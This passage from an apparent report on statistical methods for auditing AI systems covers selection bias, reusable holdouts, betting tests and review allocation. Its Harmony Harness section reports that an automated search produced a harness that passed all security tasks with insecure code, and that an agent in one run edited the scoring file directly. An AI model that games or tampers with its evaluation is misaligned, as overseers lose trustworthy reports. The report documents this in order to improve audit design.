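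The hybrid interval is never wider than the 99.5% simultaneous interval, so a near-tie no longer produces absurd values. When the winner is far ahead, it is close to the ordinary interval. Its average coverage is between 95% and about 95.5%, but it does not guarantee conditional coverage. It also requires roughly normal scores with variances the auditor can estimate.

Andrews and colleagues tried all these intervals on a fundraising experiment in which a charity wrote to 50,083 past donors. A control group received a standard letter, and the others received one of 36 offers to match their gifts. The best letter raised an average of $1.52 per person, and the runner-up raised $1.51. To measure coverage, they simulated the experiment 10,000 times by resampling the donors, treating the original averages as the true ones.

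| Type of interval (95%) | Range for the winning letter | Median width in simulations | Average coverage in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $0.83 to $2.20 | $1.88 | 92% |
| Simultaneous | $0.40 to $2.63 | $3.08 | 100% |
| Conditional | −$47.66 to $1.42 | $5.91 | 97% |
| Hybrid | $0.19 to $1.47 | $2.56 | 97% |

The winner led by only one cent, which made the conditional interval useless because it included negative donations, which are impossible. The hybrid interval was typically 17% narrower than the simultaneous one. Ordinary intervals did better here than the theory for 37 equal options suggests, but the winner's average, on which they are centered, was too high in almost every simulation, by a median of $0.61.

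In simulations with 2, 10 and 50 options and normal scores, the conditional interval was typically narrower than the simultaneous one when the best option's true lead was more than four standard errors. When the true lead was small, the conditional interval could be much wider. With 10 or 50 options, the hybrid interval was typically narrower than the simultaneous one regardless of the lead.

### Ignoring candidates that could not have won

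The Bonferroni correction makes intervals wider than necessary when most candidates had almost no chance of being selected. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes correcting only for the candidates that might plausibly have been selected if the random errors had been different. The method uses a small part of the permitted error probability to identify those candidates and the rest to construct a simultaneous interval for them. In one example, on the peaks of a time series, the interval was about 1.5 times narrower than with a full correction.

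The method drops a rival from the list only if the rival trails the winner by a large margin, which is 7.9 standard errors in an example with two candidates and 90% intervals. A refined version of the method never gives a wider interval than the full correction.

Later that year, Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, introduced the zoom correction, which has no error budget to divide in advance. Its quick version works as follows:

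1. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for all m candidates.
2. Find the candidate furthest behind the winner. If it trails by more than four margins, drop it, subtract a small amount from the permitted error and recalculate the margin for the rest.
3. Repeat until the weakest remaining candidate is within four margins. The last margin sets the lower end of the winner's interval.

The upper end uses the same steps with two margins instead of four. The lower end is stricter because luck tends to push a winner's score up. When every other candidate is far behind, the interval approaches the ordinary one.

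Like Bonferroni, the zoom correction needs only a limit on how large each candidate's error is likely to be, so it doesn't require normal scores or independent candidates. It also guarantees only average coverage. It may not help much in an audit of safe systems. With 50 candidates, the Bonferroni margin is 3.3 standard errors, so a rival must trail the winner by about 13 standard errors before the auditor can drop it. A harm rate of 2% measured on 500 tests has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the rival's measured rate must be about eight points higher than the winner's. If all 50 systems have harm rates of a few percent, the zoom interval is the same as Bonferroni's.

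### Randomized selection

Conditional intervals become so wide because the winner's score faces a hard cutoff at the runner-up's. In a method from July 2026, Bakshi and colleagues soften the cutoff by adding chance to the choice itself. When there is one winner to choose, the probability of choosing system j is proportional to

exp[score of j / (τ × standard deviation of all the scores)].

The highest-scoring system is the most likely to win but isn't certain to. The constant τ controls how random the selection is. To set it, the auditor chooses the largest acceptable average loss in score, expressed as a multiple q of the scores' standard deviation, and uses τ = q / ln m. With m = 50 systems and q = 1, a system that scores one standard deviation below the leader has 1/50 of the leader's chance of winning.

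The auditor then builds a conditional interval as before, but weights each possible score by the probability that it would have won, which the formula gives exactly, instead of cutting off the normal curve at r. The interval has conditional coverage, and because the probability rises smoothly with the score, a win over a close rival still provides useful information about the winner's true value.

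Bakshi and colleagues simulated choosing the top three of 20 candidates with normally distributed scores, and the top three of ten candidates with yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows how much wider the truncated-normal intervals were than theirs.

| Type of data | Candidates close together | Candidates well separated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 452.5% wider | 98.9% wider |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 70.3% wider | 18.5% wider |

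Data splitting gave intervals similar in width to the randomized ones but selected noticeably worse candidates. The randomized intervals were no wider than those from the zoom correction, which provides a weaker guarantee.

These results are impressive, but they apply only when randomness is added before the choice is made. An auditor who arrives after a company has released its top scorer can't add it retroactively. A company may also object to releasing its second-best system because of a random draw, though with a small q this would usually happen only when the two were close. Rare harms are a further obstacle because, for yes-or-no outcomes, the proof assumes that every true rate stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, and the simulated success rates were between about 28% and 48%.

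### Exact limits when failures are few

Most of these methods treat measured rates as roughly normal, which works for a 30% success rate but fails for a system with zero or one failure. The usual standard error of a measured rate, √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), is zero when there are no failures, so the normal formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0%. With one failure in 500 tests, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.53%.

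An exact binomial limit avoids the approximation. It is the harm rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 5%. For x failures in n tests, the auditor solves

P(x or fewer failures in n tests, if the harm rate is p) = 0.05.

With no failures, this is the equation behind the rule of three. With one failure in 500, the exact upper limit is 0.95%, nearly twice the limit from the normal approximation.

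The normal formula is unreliable even for a system fixed beforehand. If the true harm rate is 0.6%, the system will have zero or one failure in about 20% of 500-test audits. The normal upper limit will be below the true rate in all of those audits, so the error rate is about 20% instead of the intended 5%. Selection makes this worse because it favors systems with zero or one failure.

The fundraising experiment gives a rough idea of how many failures are too few for the normal approximation. Each letter went to about 930 people and only about 20 gave anything, which Andrews and colleagues call a particularly challenging case for the approximation. Their corrected estimates were still off by a median of $0.18, this time on the low side. An audit with 930 tests and a harm rate of 2% would also have only about 20 failures.

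Fresh tests, data splitting and Bonferroni all work with exact limits. For Bonferroni, the auditor replaces 0.05 in the equation with 0.05/m. Conditional limits for counts are also possible, as in the example of the 50 systems, but they are of little use when several systems have almost no failures.

### Choosing a method

| Audit situation | Suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can test the chosen system again | Fresh tests with an exact limit | Nobody used the new tests to choose or tune the system |
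| The developer won't say how many systems it tried | Fresh tests with an exact limit | The same |
| No new tests are possible, but the auditor can repeat the choice | Data splitting with an exact limit | Results for every system, with independent halves |
| The choice is final, failures are few and average coverage is enough | Bonferroni with exact limits | A full count of the systems tried |
| The choice is final, failures are common and one system is far ahead | Conditional interval | A known selection rule and roughly normal scores |
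| The choice is final, failures are common, the leaders are close and average coverage is enough | Hybrid interval or zoom correction | Scores for every system |
| Nobody has chosen yet and failures are common | Randomized selection | A developer who accepts some chance in the choice |

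## What changes when a system is tuned on the tests that measure it?

A Bonferroni correction requires a count of every system a developer tried. Nobody can supply a meaningful count when the developer uses each test result to build the next version, a practice statisticians call adaptive reuse of the test. A different score for version 1 would have led to a different version 2, so the count would have to include every version the developer might have built if the results had been different.

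### A score that rises without any improvement

Suppose a developer is building a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless. An auditor keeps 1,000 labeled requests secret and tells the developer what percentage each submitted filter gets right. The developer submits 99 filters that assign labels at random, and nearly all of them score between 46% and 54%. The developer then reverses every label from the filters that scored below 50% and submits a 100th filter, which takes a majority vote of the resulting 99.

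The 100th filter scores about 60% on the auditor's 1,000 requests. After the reversals, each random filter is right on about 51.3% of them, and the vote combines these small advantages. The advantages come from chance and don't carry over to new requests, on which the 100th filter is right half the time.

A Bonferroni correction for 100 filters gives a margin of 5.2 percentage points, so the auditor would report an accuracy of at least 54.8%. The correction fails because the developer had not fixed the 100th filter before testing began. The developer used the scores to choose among 2⁹⁹ ways of reversing the other filters. Correcting for all of them would require a margin of about 18 points, which would be valid but too loose to be useful. When an engineer reads the errors and rewrites the system, nobody can count the possible alternatives to correct for them.

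The safest remedy is to test every version on new requests, but 100 versions would then require 100,000 labeled requests. Two methods from 2015 are designed to keep one test set valid for more versions.

### The reusable holdout

A holdout is test data that the developer never sees. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls what the developer learns from it. The developer has a separate training set and can look at it freely. For each submission, the algorithm works as follows:

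1. It calculates the score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget, B. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

With a threshold of five points, the algorithm would return the training score for nearly all the random filters. The developer could still use those scores to build a majority vote, which might score 60% on the training set. Its holdout score would be about 50%, so the algorithm would reveal the gap and deduct one from the budget.

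The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any single test item can affect the answers. With n items in the holdout and noise of scale σ, replacing one item changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most

e^(2B/(σn)).

For 10,000 items, noise of one percentage point and a budget of ten, the factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22. The answers barely depend on any one item, so the developer can't learn much about the items from the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if the holdout is large enough, all the answers are probably close to the true values until the budget runs out. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it grows faster with the budget. A developer can therefore make many submissions but can overfit (tune to the quirks of the training set) only a limited number of times.

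In exchange, the auditor needs a larger test set and has to accept noisy answers. Noise of one percentage point matters little for an accuracy score of 60%, but it would hide a harm rate of 0.1%.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard reports a new score, rounded, only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

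Suppose the margin is five points and the first random filter scores 50%. Each later filter has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring above 55%, so the developer will usually see 50% every time. Without the individual scores, the developer doesn't know which filters to reverse, so the majority vote gains nothing.

The Ladder guarantees that the reported score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. Because it does not guarantee an accurate score for every submission, it avoids a known impossibility result. Blum and Hardt found that it withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a competition platform.

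The method's main drawbacks are that developers get no credit for real improvements smaller than the margin and that the test set must be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error within ε requires 1/ε³ test items, so halving the error takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for an ordinary test. Estimating a harm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about a billion items.

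The rule also depends on knowing who is submitting. A developer who opens a new account for each random filter sees all 99 scores, so the attack works again. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, for M accounts, a test set of about M/ε³ items is enough, again ignoring logarithms.

### Estimating performance after an automated search

Many developers now tune their systems with software that writes candidate prompts, scores them on example questions and keeps the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when two teams put different amounts of effort into this search. Every candidate had a true score of about 59.6%, and the test had 500 questions. Reporting the best of three candidates overstated a team's score by 1.5 points on average, and reporting the best of 50 overstated it by 4.0. When the two teams used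 the same questions, the team with 50 candidates appeared to win 94% of the time.

The paper argues that evaluators should measure the tuning procedure instead of the winning prompt. For a tuner with a budget of B tokens, the target is

θ(B) = average score, on new questions, of whatever the tuner returns.

The average covers different sets of example questions and different runs of the tuner. It corresponds to the expected harm of a selection procedure when rerun.

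The SIREN method begins after the search has ended. It freezes a shortlist of the tuner's candidates and tests them on a pool of questions that the tuner never used. It splits the pool in half at random. It uses the scores on one half to set each candidate's weight, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. SIREN repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times and accounts for each question's effect on both the scores and the weights.

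SIREN uses gradual weights because picking a single winner makes the interval unreliable when candidates are nearly tied. In one simulation, the coverage of 95% intervals fell to 89.8% with a single winner but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with gradual weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They used eleven open models, two tuners (random search and DSPy) and four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which makes 176 combinations across the two subjects. Each tuner used 100 questions and produced a shortlist of six or ten candidates. The evaluation pool had 1,251 questions for mathematics and 1,101 for law.

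| Measure | Winner's score on the whole pool | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the value under SIREN's weighting rule | 1.85 points | 0.24 points |
| Correct on whether tuning beat the default setup, under that rule | 109 of 176 | 167 of 176 |
| Average distance from each method's own target | 0.22 points | 0.24 points |
| Correct on whether tuning beat the default setup, under its own target | 165 of 176 | 165 of 176 |

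SIREN looks much better in the first two rows, which evaluate both methods by SIREN's rule. In these experiments, each candidate's weight was proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that got 30% of the questions right received only about 11% more weight than one that got 20% right. SIREN was therefore estimating something close to the plain average of the shortlist's scores. That average is usually lower than the best candidate's score, which is what a developer who plans to deploy that candidate needs to know.

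The two methods did equally well when each was judged against its own target. But this comparison treats the scores observed on the pool as the true ones, so it can't measure how much luck inflated the winner's score. The simulation with identical candidates is better evidence that the inflation is real.

The guarantee also applies only to the completed search and its frozen shortlist, although another run of the tuner might produce a different shortlist. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a tuner ten times on law questions, using five sets of examples. Under SIREN's rule, the shortlist from the first run scored 34.7% on separate questions, while the candidates returned by all ten runs averaged 35.2%. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.0 to 1.9 points, so the experiment can't show that the two scores are equivalent.

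SIREN therefore doesn't remove the need for unseen questions. If the developer reads the result and tunes the system again, the evaluation pool becomes part of the search.

### A perfect score on 30 tasks

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of tuning on a test. A harness is the software around a language model, including its prompts, tools and control logic. The researchers used a language model to rewrite a harness repeatedly and keep the better versions. The tasks came from SecRepoBench, where an agent fills in missing code in real software projects. The code must pass functional tests and block a known attack.

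One variant of the search let the model read the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new harness whose functional pass rate had not fallen. The share of its 30 tasks on which the program worked and blocked every attack rose from 46.7% with the original harness to 100%. But when the researchers inspected the winning harness's output, they found that the code was not secure.

The harness had not tampered with the grader. It ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after any edit. In a separate run without these protections, the agent edited the scoring file directly and also got 100%.

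The rule of three can't turn the 30 passes into a limit on the failure rate, because the same tasks guided the search.

The researchers also measured how much of each method's improvement carried over to new tasks. The table shows the change in the share of attacks blocked, compared with the original harness on the same tasks. "Familiar" means the new tasks involved the same types of crash as the search tasks.

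| Search method | Tasks used in the search | New tasks, familiar crashes | New tasks, unfamiliar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-harness, functionality and security | +16.6 points | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +20.0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Harmony Harness, main method | +36.6 points | +26.6 | +20.0 |

The familiar tasks show the effect of test reuse more clearly, because results on the unfamiliar ones also depend on how well a harness handles a new kind of problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier method, lost its whole gain even on familiar tasks. Some of its harnesses contained hard-coded crash types from the search tasks, including one that treated every task as the same memory error in text decoding.

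The main method kept most of its gain. Each group has only 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points, although the figures are averages over three runs. The researchers also compared several versions of their method on the same new tasks. If those results influenced the design, the final scores are slightly too high.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor can also bias a result by deciding when to stop collecting data. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a system's harm rate is below 1%. Finding no harmful outputs in a sample of 299 is enough, and a system with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass by luck in 5% of audits.

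Suppose the sample contains one harmful output and the auditor decides to continue. The exact upper limit falls below 1% after 473 outputs with one harmful, 628 with two and 773 with three. Each is a valid test if the auditor chose that sample size beforehand. An auditor who checks at all four points and stops at the first success will pass the system in about 11% of audits, more than twice the intended error rate, and will eventually pass it if the checks continue without limit.

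Continuous monitoring has the same problem. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at a sample of fixed size, but in continuous monitoring someone looks at the results every week and acts when they seem clear.

### Tests based on betting

A betting test allows any number of looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 1%. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each harmless output and by 0.1 after each harmful one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

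0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the money has at most a one-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching $20. The auditor can check after every output and reject the hypothesis as soon as it does. The amount of money is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true.

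This flexibility requires more data. The auditor needs 332 clean outputs instead of 299, or 587 outputs instead of 473 if one is harmful. If the auditor bets more boldly that no output will be harmful, the money reaches $20 after 299 clean outputs, but a single harmful output permanently reduces it to zero.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the idea to models that make decisions about people. The hypothesis is that a model's average prediction is the same for two groups. In each round, the auditor takes one person from each group and updates the money:

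new money = old money × [1 + stake × (prediction for person A − prediction for person B)].

Predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the auditor sets the stake using only earlier rounds. If the groups' average predictions are equal, the auditor can't make money on average, whatever the stake. If group A tends to get higher predictions, the auditor learns to make the stake positive, and the money grows.

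For example, suppose a model approves 70% of loan applicants in group A and 50% in group B. With the best fixed stake, 0.4, the money reaches $20 after about 73 pairs of applicants. If the approval rates are 60% and 50%, it takes about 300 pairs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed. In practice, an auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so needs somewhat more pairs. The method also works when some people are more likely to be sampled than others, provided the auditor knows those probabilities and weights the predictions accordingly.

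The test stays valid if the model changes during the audit, but the result may not apply to the current version. Reaching $20 shows that the two averages differed at some point, which may be all a regulator needs to know. In a safety audit, it would show only that the harm rate was below 1% at some point, perhaps in a version the developer has since replaced.

To certify each new version, the auditor should start again with $1 and new random outputs. Raising the amount needed to pass each time keeps the total risk of a false pass at 5%, even if nobody knows how many versions there will be. One way is to require $20 × k × (k + 1) for version k, since the error probabilities 0.05/[k(k + 1)] add up to 0.05 over infinitely many versions. With the 1.009 bet, the first version needs 408 clean outputs, the second 530 and the tenth 851. The developer may use every earlier result to build the next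 version, as long as the outputs that certify it are new.

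## How should reviewers divide their effort between top-ranked outputs and the rest?

Certifying each new version takes hundreds of fresh verdicts, which are usually the most expensive part of the audit when people give them. Ranking the outputs often takes little effort. A safety classifier can score each output for risk, or the auditor can use the system's own proxy score to see which outputs its selection step favors. The auditor then has to decide how many top-ranked outputs and how many others people should read.

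Suppose a system has produced 100,000 outputs, a classifier has given each one a risk score, and the auditor can pay for 2,000 reviews. The auditor does not yet know that 10% of the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs are harmful, as are 0.05% of the other 99,000. That makes 100 harmful outputs in the top group and about 50 in the rest, for an overall harm rate of 0.1495%.

### Two simple plans

An auditor who reviews the 2,000 highest-ranked outputs will find about 100 harmful ones, or 5% of those reviewed. This is about 34 times the overall rate, and the auditor can't correct the estimate from the verdicts alone because the other 98,000 outputs had no chance of review. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if those outputs are all harmless, to 98.1%, if they are all harmful.

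Even a useful ranking can leave most failures outside the top group. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) drew five replies to each of 5,694 prompts from each of two small open models. For each model, they ranked the prompts that had produced no failures by predicted risk, then drew 150 more replies to each. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that went on to fail for one model and 18.7% for the other, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth.

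The opposite plan is to draw all 2,000 outputs at random. The auditor should then find about three harmful ones, and the standard error of the overall rate is

√(0.001495 × 0.998505 / 2,000) ≈ 0.086 percentage points.

This sample is valid, but it contains only about 20 outputs from the top group. The standard error for that group's harm rate is 6.7 percentage points, and one such sample in eight will include no harmful outputs from the group. Pinterest has the same problem. According to *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a sample of 10,000 items would include fewer than 200 from each of the higher ranges of its risk score.

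### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

Stratified sampling lets the auditor choose how many reviews each group gets. With N_h outputs in group h and N in total, the group's share is W_h = N_h/N, and

estimated harm rate = W₁ × (sample rate in group 1) + W₂ × (sample rate in group 2).

The estimate is right on average however the auditor divides the reviews, provided every group gets some. The division does affect the variance, which is

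W₁² × (S₁²/n₁) × (1 − n₁/N₁) + W₂² × (S₂²/n₂) × (1 − n₂/N₂).

Here n_h is the number of reviews in group h, and S_h² is the variance of the group's verdicts, which equals p_h(1 − p_h) if the group's harm rate is p_h. The factor (1 − n_h/N_h) is zero when reviewers read every output in a group. The figures below omit it for partly reviewed groups, where it makes little difference.

Dividing the reviews in proportion to group size puts 20 in the top group and 1,980 in the rest. The standard error is 0.084 points, hardly better than before, because a simple random sample gives nearly the same division.

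The division that minimizes the variance is Neyman allocation, which sets n_h in proportion to N_h × S_h. It takes its name from Jerzy Neyman's paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review published by Statistics Canada, credits Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling and with dropping an earlier requirement that every item have the same chance of selection. For the 100,000 outputs, the calculation is

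top group: 1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300

rest: 99,000 × √(0.0005 × 0.9995) ≈ 2,213.

The top group gets 300/2,513 of the reviews, or about 239, and the rest gets 1,761. The standard error of the overall rate falls to 0.056 points. A simple random sample would need about 4,700 reviews to match that. The standard error for the top group falls from 6.7 points to 1.9, or to 1.7 after correcting for reviewers having read almost a quarter of the group.

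Neyman allocation gives 88% of the reviews to the lower-ranked outputs, even though almost all of them are harmless, because that group is 99 times as large and a small error in its estimated harm rate has a large effect on the estimated total. For rare harms, S_h is also close to the square root of the harm rate, so the top group is sampled only 13 times as heavily as the rest even though its harm rate is 200 times as high.

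The auditor has to guess the harm rates to calculate the allocation, and a bad guess can badly misdirect the reviews. For example, if the auditor assumes that the rest contains no harm, the formula assigns it no reviews. The auditor can reduce this risk by starting with a rough division and revising it. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that updates its estimate of each group's spread as verdicts arrive and directs later reviews accordingly.

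### Weighting by inclusion probability

Groups are a special case of a more general method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The auditor records each item's inclusion probability, π, and calculates

estimated harm rate = (1/N) × sum of 1/π over the harmful items in the sample.

An item with a one-in-ten chance of review counts as ten items when reviewers do see it, so on average it counts once. Under the Neyman allocation above, a harmful output from the top group counts as 1,000/239 ≈ 4.2 outputs, and one from the rest counts as 99,000/1,761 ≈ 56. If reviewers find 24 in the top group and one in the rest, the estimate is

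(24 × 4.2 + 1 × 56) / 100,000 ≈ 0.16%.

An auditor who forgot the weights would report 25 out of 2,000, or 1.25%.

With this estimator, every item can have its own probability. Pinterest has used a close relative of it every day for more than a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to

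number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives every viewed item a nonzero chance of review, and items without a score get a typical one. The score affects only the chance of review, and a separate language model decides whether the item violates the policy. Compared with sampling by views alone, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

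Because the weights undo the effect of the score, a worse classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues simulated classifiers that were progressively worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration.

Raising the score to a higher power makes sampling favor high-scoring items more heavily. In tests, a power of 1 made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did, and a power of 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. A power of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1 did. At that setting, low-scoring items rarely enter the sample, and a violating one that does has a very large weight.

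Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had the same problem when they estimated accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. They used a smaller model's uncertainty to choose which questions to label. Weighting individual questions did no better than uniform sampling, because the larger model was sometimes uncertain where the smaller one was confident, and those questions dominated the estimate. They then allocated labels to groups of questions instead, adding 0.75 to each group's assumed standard deviation so that no group would get too few labels. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than under uniform sampling.

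Adding 0.75 to each group's standard deviation is too cautious for rare harms. A yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no group can then be sampled more than 1.67 times as heavily as another. In the example, the top group would get 27 reviews instead of 239, and the standard error would be 0.076 points.

### Different aims need different allocations

The table compares four ways to spend the 2,000 reviews.

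| Reviews in the top group and the rest | Standard error, overall rate (points) | Standard error, top group (points) | Harmful outputs found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 and 1,980 (simple random sample) | 0.086 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 239 and 1,761 (Neyman allocation) | 0.056 | 1.9 | 25 |
| All 1,000, plus 1,000 drawn at random from the rest | 0.070 | 0 | 100 |
| The 2,000 highest-ranked | No estimate | 0 | 100 |

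An auditor who wants the harm rate among top-ranked outputs should review all of them. If the ranking is uninformative below the top 1,000, drawing the other 1,000 reviews at random finds almost as many harmful outputs as the allocation in the last row. It also gives a better overall estimate than a simple random sample. If the ranking is still informative further down, the allocation in the last row would find somewhat more harmful outputs.

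Finding at least one failure takes far fewer reviews. The auditor has a 95% chance of finding one with 29 reviews in the top group, compared with about 2,000 in a simple random sample. But the classifier already detects failures of that kind. For a 95% chance of finding a failure it ranked low, the auditor would need to review about 6,000 of the remaining outputs.

For one of Broadwater and Broadwater's models, five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the share of unsafe replies, but not to list the prompts that needed fixing. The share was 7.5% with either five or 150 replies per prompt, while the number of prompts known to produce a failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

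Tax authorities have long had to both estimate unpaid tax and collect it. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to make the estimate, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect what is owed. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past audits to test whether one program could do both. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of revenue, but a model trained on those returns gave substantially biased population estimates. The paper's own design takes some returns from the top of the ranking, groups the others by predicted risk and samples more often from the riskier groups. It brings in comparable revenue, and inverse-probability weighting makes its estimates unbiased, though they vary more.

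The best allocation changes again when the auditor may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting tests to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. A language model predicts the outcome for each prompt, and people label a few. Neyman allocation rarely chooses prompts with confident predictions, because their expected variance is low. But a surprising label has a larger weight if its prompt was unlikely to be chosen, and each bet must leave the auditor with money even after the worst possible label. The auditor therefore has to bet cautiously, and the money grows slowly even if no surprise occurs.

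As a result, Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead give every prompt a minimum chance of selection, which rises in proportion to the largest amount by which the model's prediction could turn out too high. This method needed fewer labels than the other methods in their simulations and on two real datasets.

### Splitting checks between anomalous and ordinary records

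ReplayAudit (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is designed to find at least one violation. It is meant for a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company followed the agreed procedure. The company records every training step and seals the records so that it can't edit them later. The auditor then picks some steps, reruns them from saved checkpoints and compares the results with the records.

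The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their recorded losses and update sizes are. About 80% of the checks go to random steps from the most anomalous 15%, and the others go to steps drawn uniformly from all that remain. The probability of selecting at least one bad step is

1 − P(the anomalous draw misses) × P(the uniform draw then misses).

For example, suppose 5 of 100 steps are bad and two of those are among the 15 most anomalous. With 12 checks, a reviewer picks ten steps at random from the anomalous group, then two from the 90 steps still unchecked. The first ten checks miss both bad steps in the group with probability (5 × 4)/(15 × 14) = 9.5%. If they do, the other two checks miss all five bad steps with probability (85 × 84)/(90 × 89) = 89%. The chance of selecting at least one bad step is therefore 91.5%. Uniform sampling needs 37 checks to reach 90%.

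Xia and colleagues calculated how many checks an audit needs for a 90% chance of detecting each of three kinds of violation. They then timed audits of those sizes on a single honest training run.

| Violation | Bad steps in the anomalous group | Checks, ReplayAudit | Checks, uniform sampling | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high | 2 of 5 | 12 | 37 | −49% |
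| Learning rate four times too high | 5 of 10 | 6 | 20 | −67% |
| Skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 46 | 37 | +38% |

Audit time falls less than the number of checks because checking one step can require rerunning several earlier ones. In the last row, the auditor gains nothing from checking all 15 anomalous steps and relies on the other 31 checks.

A real auditor wouldn't know which row applies. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks using the true locations of the bad steps. The company also writes the records that determine the ranking, and sealing them doesn't prevent it from reporting smooth, false values. The uniform draw protects against this, but with four or fewer checks, rounding assigns them all to the anomalous group. An auditor with a small budget should reserve at least one check for the uniform draw.

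### Two-phase review

All these designs have two phases. First a cheap method scores every item, then people or expensive tests check a sample. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) allows the second phase to run in waves, so that early results can guide later sampling. Its confidence intervals account for this, provided every item's chance of review stays above a fixed minimum in each wave.

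The scores can also enter the estimate directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a model's predictions for many items with human verdicts on a few. For a harm rate and a simple random sample of reviews, the estimate is

λ × (average prediction over all outputs) + average of (verdict − λ × prediction) over the reviewed outputs.

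The second part corrects the errors of the first. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The auditor ignores the model when λ = 0 and relies on it fully when λ = 1.

When harm is rare, a poor choice of λ can make the estimate much worse. Suppose the model flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, like the judge in the earlier example of false alarms. It flags about 1,130 of the 100,000 outputs, and about 135 of those flagged are harmful. People review a random sample of 2,000 outputs. The standard error is 0.086 percentage points without the model but 0.22 with λ = 1, because the correction must remove about a thousand false alarms. The best value, λ ≈ 0.12, reduces the standard error only slightly, to 0.082, even though the model is fairly accurate.

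The same flags are far more useful for deciding which outputs people should review. If the auditor treats flagged and unflagged outputs as two groups, Neyman allocation assigns about 463 reviews to the flagged group, and the standard error falls to 0.035 points. A simple random sample contains only about three harmful outputs, and combining it with predictions cannot add more.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, compared these options for measuring the accuracy of image classifiers. They divided the images into ten groups, in one version by the predicted chance that the classifier was right. On one data set, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling, and on another it saved none. Once they stratified the sample, adding predictions to the estimate made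 almost no difference.

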